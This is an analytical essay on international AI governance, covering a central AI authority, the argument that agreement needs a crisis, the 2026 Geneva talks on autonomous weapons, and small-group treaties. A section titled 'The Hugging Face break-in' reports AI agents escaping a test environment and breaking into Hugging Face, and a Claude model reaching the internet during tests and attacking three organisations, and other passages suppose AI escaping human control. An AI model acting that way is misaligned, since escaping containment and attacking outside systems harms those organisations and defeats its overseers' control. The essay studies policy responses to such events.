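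Cihon and colleagues think that a well-designed central body could be worth having, but that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation because it would be hard to reform and would hinder better efforts. They also suggest that the real problem may be geopolitical. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had American support from the start, so their success may owe more to American power than to their structure. If the leading states do not want limits on AI, holding all the talks in one body will not change their minds.

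The paper predates the current generation of AI systems and the summits that began in 2023. It recommended watching whether the existing bodies would organise themselves, and the fragmented response that Chesterman described in 2026 suggests that they had not done so well enough. Many recent proposals are also narrower than the general AI organisation that some people wanted in 2020. A body concerned only with the most capable systems needn't deal with driverless cars or privacy, so it avoids some of the problems of too broad a remit. It would still have to choose between strict rules and wide membership, because the states it most needs as members have the most to lose from strict rules.

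### Mistakes that nobody can escape

A central authority would prevent some mistakes but spread others. Suppose ten national regulators each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a system that could cause a worldwide disaster. If they judge independently, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one approves it. A single regulator with the same skill would have a 10 per cent chance of approving it. Bostrom argues more generally that as more actors become able to take a dangerous step on their own, the chance that at least one does approaches certainty.

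Now suppose the mistake is to require a safety method that does not work. A single regulator would impose it on the whole world 10 per cent of the time. Ten independent regulators would almost never all make the same mistake, and the countries that chose differently would show the others what had gone wrong. Centralisation is therefore most attractive where one error anywhere would harm everyone and least attractive where people are still learning which rules work, and advanced AI probably fits both descriptions.

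An abusive world authority would be harder to remove than a bad national government. People could not vote it out, flee to another country or seek help from foreign states. If a tyrannical group had a 1 per cent chance each year of taking permanent control of such an authority, the chance of this happening within a century would be about 63 per cent. A 1 per cent yearly chance of an irreversible AI disaster without the authority would give the same figure. People who disagree about central authority often disagree about which risk is larger, and nobody can reliably measure either.

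The usual reply is to give the body narrow powers. It could license very large training runs and inspect the data centres capable of them, but have no army, taxes or authority over other uses of AI. For surveillance systems, Bostrom also suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before anyone can use them. Cihon and colleagues mention clauses that make an institution expire unless its members renew it.

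These safeguards have drawbacks. Each additional party whose permission is required can also block legitimate action, which brings back some of the vetoes the authority was meant to overcome. The authority's remit may also be hard to keep narrow. As methods improve, projects below a licensing threshold can become dangerous, just as they can under a fixed cap on computing power. The authority would then have to supervise smaller and smaller projects or let dangerous ones through. Baruch foresaw a similar problem with atomic energy, saying that the line between dangerous and harmless work would need constant re-examination. Whoever redraws such a line decides how much power the authority has. Narrow powers are therefore most realistic while dangerous AI still requires large numbers of scarce chips.

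### Consent to a power above consent

Even a well-designed authority would need the consent of the states it was supposed to control. The United States and China would probably accept a strict treaty on advanced AI more readily than binding decisions from a body that could outvote them, so if they won't agree to the treaty, they probably won't agree to the body either. One superpower could avoid the need for consent by dominating the others, as Bostrom's argument allows, but fear of that outcome is a major cause of the race.

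One alternative is to start with a weaker authority. After the Baruch Plan failed, the UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952, and states created the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. Signore Galilei's blog essay *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that limited, targeted enforcement may also be far more feasible for AI than a powerful monopoly. But three countries had tested nuclear weapons by 1957, and the agency did not take those weapons away. An equally modest AI agency might improve safety without restraining the most dangerous competition.

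Another reply is that states have sometimes agreed to a procedure for making decisions instead of approving each one. In 1951 France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries created the European Coal and Steel Community, whose High Authority could make binding decisions about industries essential to war. The treaty was limited to fifty years and expired in 2002. These states had recently fought each other, so former enemies can agree to share control. But West Germany was disarmed and still under Allied supervision, and it gained equal treatment by joining. Neither the United States nor China is in that position over AI, and each would have to give up control of an industry in which it hopes to lead.

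## The case that agreement will come only after a crisis

Several writers think only a disaster would persuade the United States and China to accept limits on AI. A crisis could make continued development, the default outcome, look much worse to the governments that had been content with it. Their argument doesn't require a new voting rule or a world authority.

### How a crisis could move a reluctant state

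In the earlier example of seven states negotiating a limit on AI training, the most reluctant state would accept a limit of only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, partly because it gained just 0.02 from the group reaching any decision.

Suppose an AI accident frightens this state's public, and reaching some decision becomes worth 0.22 to its government. The state's limit then rises to 0.3. If the accident also convinces its leaders that unrestricted development endangers them, they may think a strict rule would harm them only half as much as before, which would raise the limit to 0.6. The group could then agree on 0.5, the limit of the next most reluctant state.

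The effect may not last. If the public's fear is all that has changed, and the extra 0.2 halves every six months, the state's limit falls to 0.15 after a year. Diplomats who took a year to draft a treaty would miss most of the opportunity.

An accident that alarmed only the other six states would leave the result at 0.1.

### Treaties in the drawer

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House research paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), sets out the argument in most detail. It attributes the deadlock to several causes besides the rivalry between the United States and China. Middle powers want access to the leaders' chips and models, so they have little interest in strict rules. Regulators have far less money than AI companies. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million over two years, which by the paper's estimate is less than the major private labs spend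 in a week. Governments also disagree about what AI can do and whose evidence to trust.

The authors suggest three kinds of crisis that might break the deadlock. AI failures could spread through financial markets and freeze them, autonomous weapons could cross a line and provoke a deadly response, or people could lose control of an AI system. Leaders would then have to decide quickly, and objectors would find it harder to hold out. The authors don't want a crisis, and they call preparing for one "second-best".

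Their most successful example is the financial crisis of 2007–08. Banks were failing in all the major economies at the same time, and experts understood how the trouble was spreading. Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed, and officials had emergency powers. Governments turned an existing forum into the stronger Financial Stability Board and agreed on the Basel III rules, which set how much capital banks must hold. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, although the crisis had hurt them too.

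Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare before an AI crisis. Their main proposal is to draft treaties in advance, with a fixed core and separate modules for different emergencies. Governments would also agree on red lines that trigger set responses, give their AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and keep private channels of communication open with their rivals. Developers would build shutdown mechanisms into their systems.

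To prepare a treaty in advance, governments would have to agree on its core obligations, which they cannot do now. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest settling the text first and leaving enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until later. But reluctant states object most to those points, so the hardest bargaining would still come after the disaster. A draft would at least save time on definitions and technical details.

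The Chernobyl accident shows how useful it can be to have guidelines ready before a crisis. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and five months later states adopted two conventions, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and one on emergency assistance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had already published guidelines on both subjects, so negotiators could work from them. But the conventions did not restrict reactor construction. A similar response to an AI accident would be an agreement on incident warnings, which is much easier to reach than a limit on development.

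### Reacting after deployment

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht thinks agreements made before powerful AI arrives are close to impossible. He wants most of the people working on them to prepare for reactions after deployment instead.

Part of his case is about national incentives. Like Wilkinson and colleagues, he thinks the United States has little need of a treaty to regulate its own companies. Most of what it might want from other countries is unrelated to AI, such as military bases or manufacturing. Washington would distrust any country that joined a Chinese-led effort, and he thinks inspections would burden the United States as well as China. Middle powers know less about AI than the states they would be trying to restrain, and their proposals can look like a ploy to catch up.

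Leicht also thinks diplomacy is too slow, because governments keep changing their minds about what kind of problem AI is. Officials might spend years trading concessions over deepfakes and copyright, then have to start again when their leaders decide that AI is a security matter. He points out that the European Union's AI Act began as a technical law on a marginal subject and almost failed once AI became politically important.

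Leicht's historical example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The First World War had ended four years earlier, but the victors were still in an expensive naval arms race. He says they agreed only when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more naval power.

This is a poor example of a crisis producing an agreement, though it does show incentives changing. The naval race continued after the war, and the cost of the race led to the treaty. The cost of data centres might similarly lead governments to negotiate without an accident. The treaty also left a gap, because it limited the number of battleships but not of cruisers, and the navies competed in cruisers instead. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

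Leicht expects AI agreements to be narrow too. He imagines heads of government meeting late at night to settle many small deals, each on a single danger, such as AI-assisted work on pathogens. His preferred model is the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which China and Russia supported, although it did not last. He also warns that rushed settlements can go badly wrong. At Versailles in 1919, leaders who wanted to punish Germany sidelined their experts, and Leicht thinks the treaty they wrote helped destabilise Europe for decades.

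### Whether institutions need a crisis

Chesterman makes the broadest historical claim, that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". He argues that the League of Nations would not have existed without the First World War, nor the United Nations without the Second, and he traces the IAEA to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

The League and the UN fit his claim well, but neither war ended the veto. The League needed unanimity for most decisions. In 1945 smaller states objected to the great powers' veto in the UN Security Council, but they gave way because the great powers would not join without it. Even after wars that killed tens of millions of people, the strongest states would not let others outvote them. An AI disaster might likewise produce a new organisation whose decisions the United States or China could block.

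The IAEA fits less well. After the Baruch Plan failed, President Eisenhower proposed a new agency in 1953, largely to share civilian nuclear technology, and it did not begin work until twelve years after the bombings. If governments took that long after an AI crisis, they would be regulating very different systems from the ones that caused it.

Chesterman himself mentions the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a case of swift action. Scientists had warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. States signed a general convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica. The hole alarmed the public and probably helped bring about the protocol, but it had not caused a disaster, and scientists had not yet established that CFCs had caused it. Whether the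 protocol is an exception therefore depends on whether a frightening discovery counts as a crisis.

Conditions for agreement were also unusually good. Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, they could expect to sell substitutes, and the United States wanted a treaty. Similarly, only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, but they have no obvious substitute to sell, and the United States is reluctant to accept global rules.

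Other major agreements have come about without a disaster to prompt them. In 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep military bases and nuclear explosions out of Antarctica, and in 1995 the World Trade Organization ended an accused state's power to block sanctions. But neither agreement made a great power give up a technology it hoped to lead in, and Chesterman's claim is more plausible for agreements that require this.

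Lists of institutions that followed crises are weak evidence, because crises are common. Suppose major crises happen at random, once every five years on average, and have no effect on institutions. About 86 per cent of new institutions would still appear within ten years after a crisis. A fair test would also count the crises that led to no new institution and the institutions that states created without a recent crisis.

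### Crises that produced little

Wilkinson and colleagues include two crises that led to little international change. One was the WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017, which encrypted people's files and demanded payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and did about $8 billion of damage. Britain reorganised how it handled cyber emergencies, but the main international effect was to clarify existing norms, for example that states should not attack hospitals. Wilkinson and colleagues think little else changed because no international institution had jurisdiction or a plan ready.

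The COVID-19 pandemic was far worse, with more than 7 million deaths in official figures and 19 to 36 million in estimates of excess deaths. Governments competed for vaccines and argued about where the virus came from. They later adopted a pandemic agreement, but Wilkinson and colleagues say its guidance on important matters, such as fair access to vaccines, is missing or not binding.

The pandemic is a serious problem for the crisis argument, because it harmed every major power in a field that already had a world organisation. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that the World Health Organization was too weak and that governments never agreed on the facts or on who was to blame. That is plausible, but they drew their conditions for success largely from the three cases they use to illustrate them, and many other explanations would fit so few cases equally well.

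Climate change is a slower example. Chesterman notes that scientists broadly agree about the problem, yet action remains difficult. He thinks acting on AI could be harder still, because AI moves faster and there is no such agreement about its risks.

### Why an AI crisis might not help

The most useful kind of crisis is probably a near miss. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. It badly frightened both governments but left them able to negotiate, and within a year they had set up a hotline and signed a limited ban on nuclear tests.

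An AI crisis might be too small to frighten anyone or too large to recover from. Governments can usually restart frozen financial markets, but they may not be able to regain control of an AI system that has escaped human control. If one in five serious AI accidents were irreversible and governments acted only after the third, the chance that all three were recoverable would be about 51 per cent. Even a recoverable accident could come too late for some remedies. If a developer had already published a model's weights, for example, governments could not use a treaty to recall all the copies.

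A crisis can also make rivals compete harder. After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the United States greatly increased its spending on missiles and space. An AI accident might similarly show governments how powerful the technology is and make them want more of it. In the seven-state example, suppose an accident made any decision worth 0.12 to the most reluctant state but also doubled that state's loss from restraint. The state's limit would still be 0.1. If the accident badly damaged only one country's AI industry, its rival might see a chance to pull ahead.

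Governments might also disagree about what had happened. An attack by an AI agent acting on its own could look like the work of a hostile state, and AI companies hold most of the evidence about how their systems behave. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend joint investigations, but investigators might need records from a company in the country under suspicion, whose government would have to let them in when trust was lowest.

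### The Hugging Face break-in

A smaller incident in 2026 offers a partial test. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, reported that unauthorised message boards were central to the breach and that OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had also reached the internet during tests that summer and attacked three organisations.

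Governments took several steps on AI in the following months, but some of these had other causes.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Did the break-in cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers | 2 August | No, the law had already set the date |
| The White House and six companies signed a voluntary accord | 29 September | Unclear, because the debate behind it began in the spring |
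| President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety | early October | No sign that it did |
| The EU asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information | October | Largely yes |

The European Union's response has the clearest link to the incident. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of european commissions ai office* shows that officials were already expecting the AI Office's new powers in August, after concern about Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. The break-in then gave the office a reason to use them. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The office also wrote to other providers of the most advanced models, so not all of its questions came from the break-in.

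By early December the European Commission was preparing formal investigations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission could fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. But the AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same question. If the lawyers are right, even a law that governments passed before the crisis may not cover it.

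The United States accord of 29 September covered internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

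The accord came about two months after OpenAI's disclosure, but the timing alone does not show that the break-in caused it. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) described White House officials arguing in May over how to regulate the release of models that were very good at finding software flaws. Chesterman says such worries led the administration to arrange voluntary government checks before release. So fear of what a model could do had already changed American policy a little, without a disaster.

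Diplomacy between the United States and China also began before the break-in. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* reported that the two presidents agreed at their May summit to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found little sign of progress there on the main technology disputes. In October, after the break-in, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported Trump's refusal, although the crisis argument would predict more willingness to cooperate.

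This is consistent with Wilkinson and colleagues' account, which implies that the break-in should have had little effect on international rules. The damage was far smaller than in any of their three scenarios, it did not hit the United States and China equally, and no international institution was ready to respond. But it counts against the hope that a warning will be enough. OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its own agents, so there was little dispute about the basic facts, and the strongest response came from regulators who already had the power to act.

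## The talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

Since 2013 governments have been discussing autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. In November 2026 most of the states involved wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty, but a few, including Russia and the United States, did not. The talks therefore test two claims in the pessimistic argument, that consensus favours the status quo and that nobody is blamed for failing to act. The argument should hold well for weapons, so failure in these talks is weaker evidence about agreements on shared science or incident warnings.

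### A convention run by consensus

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. Its main text is a framework, and five protocols set the rules on particular weapons. They cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after fighting. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it. States agreed the laser protocol in 1995, before such weapons had come into use. It had 111 parties in May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the 2026 conference.

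Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) repeats the Guardian's observation that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The parties added a protocol in 2003, but it mainly concerns clearing unexploded munitions.

The parties decide everything by consensus, even the agenda of a meeting. Many other forums let a majority settle procedural disputes, as Magnus Løvold (2026) points out in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. He works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. He cites Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who thinks consensus began as an aspiration and became "a requirement without which action is impossible".

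Despite this practice, the convention lets a majority of its parties start negotiations on a new protocol. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, drew attention to Article 8, under which any party can propose a protocol. If at least 65 parties agree, the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference to negotiate it. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol the same way states adopted the convention, by consensus, so the majority could still be unable to finish the negotiations.

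### Thirteen years of preparation

In November 2013 the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts the following spring. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has led the work since 2017, according to the Stockholm institute SIPRI. Other states and campaign groups can attend its meetings, but only the parties take part in decisions. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. A review conference in 2021 ended without an agreement to negotiate, although dozens of states wanted one.

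In 2023, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a binding agreement by 2026 (Creutz, 2026, *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*). The parties gave the experts a smaller task, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to a United Nations record. The experts could therefore spend three years on the contents of a document without anyone deciding whether it would be binding.

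Support for negotiations grew quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that in September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the chair's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. The peace organisation WILPF reported that the number passed 70 during one week of talks in March 2026, partly because a group of African states joined. The parties' formal meetings made slower progress. Reaching Critical Will reported that their 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that the experts' Dutch chair expected states to miss Guterres's deadline and saw a risk that some would pursue a separate treaty.

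The experts agreed on their elements in early September 2026. The text calls for a responsible human chain of command, limits on the targets, duration and area of an attack, and a way to stop the weapon where feasible. It also states that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objected that the experts had mostly restated general principles of humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. They had not agreed to ban autonomous weapons aimed at people, or unpredictable ones, even though a ban on the latter had wide support. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a Washington Post report, based on documents and three sources, that American and Russian representatives had removed several safeguards from the draft.

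Meanwhile, the UN General Assembly voted on the subject every year. The table shows the votes in its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member.

| Year | In favour | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | a report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | completion of the experts' elements, with a view to future negotiations |
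| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | negotiations on an instrument by the convention's parties |

Russia voted against all four resolutions. The United States, the most important supporter of the first two, opposed the others. In October 2026 Israel, Belarus and North Korea joined them in voting against, and China abstained. Overall support stayed high even as the resolutions became more demanding.

### What governments asked for

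In a working paper of 4 November 2026, the United States argued that a non-binding document would be easier to revise as technology and military practice changed, and that states could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

Russia likewise argued that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. Jurist reports that Russia also cited an earlier paper in which it had argued that the experts must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, and do so by consensus.

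Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Their side argued that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. After so many years of discussion, the seven wanted governments to settle their remaining differences during negotiations rather than debate them again beforehand.

The American point about flexibility is serious because amending a protocol is slow. But it applies better to technical limits than to a general duty, such as keeping a human able to stop an attack, because such a duty need not go out of date when the technology changes. The claim that existing law is enough is weakest for unpredictable weapons, because the law requires commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants but does not settle how well they must be able to foresee what a machine will attack.

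| Proposal or decision | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | a non-binding document | first version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | a draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | a draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | an instrument of undecided legal force | 2028 | 10 a year |

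### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni presided. The first dispute was about observers' speaking rights. The European Union has attended as an observer since 1995, and in recent years had used its speaking time to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russia wanted to confine observers to a slot at the end of the day and to end the whole slot if any party complained that a speaker was being political. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. The United States also objected to Russia's conditions.

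The same dispute had stopped two smaller CCW meetings from adopting their agendas the week before. On the Monday Russia blocked the conference's agenda too, and the other delegations continued in informal, closed meetings to get round its objection.

A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 began those meetings with the support of a clear majority. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. According to Jurist, that count covers states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The most detailed account of what happened to the proposal is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He criticizes the outcome and relied partly on what delegates told him, but the final wording he reports matches the adopted text.

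| Time | State of the draft |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | experts to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | all the main terms disputed, with "consider and formulate" offered in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
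| Friday night | first a plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that was presumed to be a protocol, then the same without the presumption |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| About 3.30 a.m. | "elaborate" instead of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

The 2 a.m. version no longer committed anyone to a treaty. Russia still refused it, reportedly because of the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Delegates said the head of the Russian delegation had told them he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The conference adopted the weaker text before 5 a.m.

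### What the final document commits states to

日本時事新聞 checked the version of the final document that the UN's disarmament office posted as adopted. Under that document, the experts are to draw up, by consensus, an instrument setting out how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how states should carry out that law. They will also consider whether the law needs further development. In a 2028 report, they will recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The experts must also agree on the report by consensus, so Russia, the United States or any other party can block a recommendation for a protocol.

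The mandate allows ten days of meetings in each of two years. The seven states had wanted more than those twenty days for 2027 alone. Ten days cost an estimated $348,700, so money is hardly the main obstacle.

The Swiss foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Swiss officials also argued that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it more pessimistically.

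The Swiss view has some basis. The previous mandate required only elements of an instrument, while the new one requires the experts to write the instrument itself, in two years instead of three. But the parties put off deciding whether it would be binding, which had divided them for a decade, and the states that prefer a non-binding text can still insist on one.

### How far the least willing state explains it

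The protocol proposal would probably have passed under majority voting. If all 98 states in the campaign's count are parties to the convention, they make up 77 per cent of its membership, which is above two-thirds. But some of them were only open to the idea and might have abstained.

The First Committee's vote in New York is a better comparison. On 29 October, the committee voted 163 to 5 to call on the convention's parties to begin negotiations. Three weeks later, the parties declined to do so at a conference where any party could block a decision. The two bodies have different members, and a government can support a recommendation more readily than a mandate to write binding law. Even so, such a wide gap is hard to explain without the difference in decision rules.

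The details also fit the model, in which a state's limit is what it will tolerate rather than what it prefers. The United States wanted an explicitly non-binding document on a slower timetable, but it did not block a text that has a 2028 deadline and leaves open whether the result will be binding. Russia would not accept "negotiate" but tolerated "elaborate". The wording on legal force was weakened to what the objectors could accept, while the majority kept its deadline.

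*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to two EU diplomats who spoke to Politico, the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules, as Russia did. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Even without Russia, these states would still have stopped a protocol. But Løvold names only Russia as refusing the 2 a.m. text, so without Russia the conference might have agreed to negotiate prohibitions and restrictions, with their legal force still undecided.

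The treaty's supporters made most of the concessions, because ending without a decision would have been worse for them than for the objectors. The experts' mandate was about to expire, and the talks could not continue on the same footing without a new one. On the last day, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "We cannot leave the table with empty hands" (The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, 2026). In the model's terms, states like Brazil gained a lot from reaching any decision, so they would agree to a very weak one, while Russia could accept having none. The default was also moving in the objectors' favour, since armed forces had already used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

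The quarrel over observers fits the model less well because it was about the war in Ukraine, not how strict the rules on weapons should be. In Geneva, the consensus rule let one government hold up talks over an unrelated grievance, even though nearly everyone wanted to discuss the subject. The link between the two issues hindered cooperation, whereas Keohane expected such links to help it.

The decision rule may also matter less than the power to enforce a decision. Without the consensus rule, a majority could have adopted a protocol but, as Maggi and Morelli's argument implies, it could not have made Russia or the United States accept it. The protocol would still have lacked the states whose weapons matter most.

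### Who took the blame, and what it cost them

Press coverage of the talks identified the countries being blamed, so the claim that nobody can tell who is responsible when a large body fails to act is false in this case. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) named Russia in its headline. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, activists blamed both Russia and the United States.

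However, the public learned this from reporters and campaigners, not from the official record. The important bargaining took place in private. In the final document, the parties acknowledge that they failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, but they do not name the objectors or give their reasons.

Blame was also uneven. Russia argued its objections openly and took most of the criticism. Some reports also blamed the United States, but Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey rarely appeared in the headlines, although they too had reportedly resisted binding rules. The evidence against them comes largely from two unnamed diplomats. In Japan's case, 日本時事新聞 could not find any published record of what the government had said at the conference and had to rely on a 2024 position paper. Like the silent ministers in Novak's study, these governments escaped attention, but they had no defeat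 to hide, because they got a result they could accept while another state objected.

There is little sign that being named harmed either of the main objectors, Russia and the United States. No government had announced a penalty within two weeks of the conference, though that is too short a time to judge. The longer record is better evidence. Russia had publicly voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, and its position had not softened by the end of 2026. The United States joined the opponents in 2025. In October 2026 the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and in the week of the conference President Trump still reached an understanding on military AI with China's President Xi Jinping. Russia was already under heavy sanctions for invading Ukraine, so criticism over a disarmament text could add little pressure.

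Fear of blame may still have had a weaker effect. Either government could have blocked the text and ended the conference with no result, but both let it pass, perhaps to avoid being held responsible for a collapse. They may equally have decided that twenty days of meetings on a document whose legal force was undecided would do them no harm. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. If fear of blame did play a part, it was enough to keep the talks going but not to produce a commitment.

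In this case, people knew who was mainly responsible but could not punish them. Publishing the positions of all 128 governments would still be worthwhile because it could put pressure on quieter opponents such as Britain and Japan, whose allies, voters and domestic campaign groups care more about such criticism than the Russian government does.

### A treaty without the objectors

After the conference, Løvold wrote that serious states would have to pursue rules elsewhere. Grete Herlofson, who leads the Norwegian Red Cross, had already urged Norway to prepare a parallel process inspired by the landmine treaty and the later ban on cluster munitions. Through such a process, states that wanted a treaty could write one without permission from Russia or the United States.

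They could write a stronger text, which could include the two bans the ICRC wants and would not need a word like "elaborate" to win anyone's agreement. Binding rules could constrain what members buy and develop, and perhaps what their companies sell. Members might also refuse to take part in operations that use prohibited weapons, which would matter to an ally such as the United States.

A treaty would have little direct effect on the most worrying weapons, because Russia, the United States and Israel are leading arms producers that oppose binding rules and would be unlikely to join. Japan's government argued in 2024 that rules need the participation of all the states with advanced technology. This matters to a country with armed rivals next door, which would otherwise give up weapons that its neighbours keep. Members may also leave a treaty once they feel endangered, as several European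 states recently left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

Checking compliance would be difficult even among members. Uppsala University (2026) notes that developers can build autonomous weapons on civilian hardware and adapt a model made for logistics or surveillance to choose targets. An inspector may learn little about what a drone's software can do by looking at the drone, and an update could quickly change its capabilities.

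A protocol within the convention would have had many of the same weaknesses, because it too would have bound only the states that accepted it. The objectors were blocking a protocol they could have declined to join. Their resistance suggests that they expected it to matter even without them, perhaps by changing what their allies would tolerate or by making such weapons less respectable. Or they may simply have wanted to avoid the embarrassment of staying out.

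A separate treaty would therefore probably achieve more than another two years of talks if the aim is clear rules for the states that want them. It would do much less to restrain the main producers soon, but the consensus process has not restrained them either, and nothing in the new mandate makes that likely by 2028. Supporters would find it harder to say how many of the 98 states would join. A state can support negotiations in Geneva knowing that Russia and the United States will block them, but it may be less willing to join a treaty that would bind it but not those two countries.

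## Whether an AI agreement needs all states or only a few

Most countries could join a treaty on autonomous weapons and most of the weapons could still fall outside it. Advanced AI is even more concentrated, because nearly all the companies that build the most capable systems are American or Chinese. An agreement between the United States and China might therefore restrain more development than one among the other 191 members of the UN. But both governments are fairly content to have no agreement. If they did reach one, every other country would have to live with what they decided.

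### The case for a small group

Chatham House reports that the United States and China together outspend the rest of the world on AI. It puts private investment in American AI at $110 billion and China's expected investment for 2025 at $98 billion. A limit on the largest training runs would mostly affect companies in these two countries. Inspectors would have fewer sites to visit, and each government would know whom to retaliate against if it caught the other cheating.

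A smaller group also has fewer members who can object. If each state independently has a 98 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all of them accept it is about 96 per cent for two states and 7.5 per cent for 128. Talks among a few states can also avoid unrelated quarrels, like the one over observers that held up the weapons conference in Geneva.

The limited nuclear test ban of 1963 is an encouraging precedent for starting with only a few states. Years of talks in larger conferences had failed to produce a ban. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled the text in Moscow in less than two weeks, then invited all other states to join, and more than a hundred did. France and China refused. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, but the three original parties could tolerate that. The parties to an AI agreement might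 find it much harder to tolerate an outsider building systems they had forbidden themselves.

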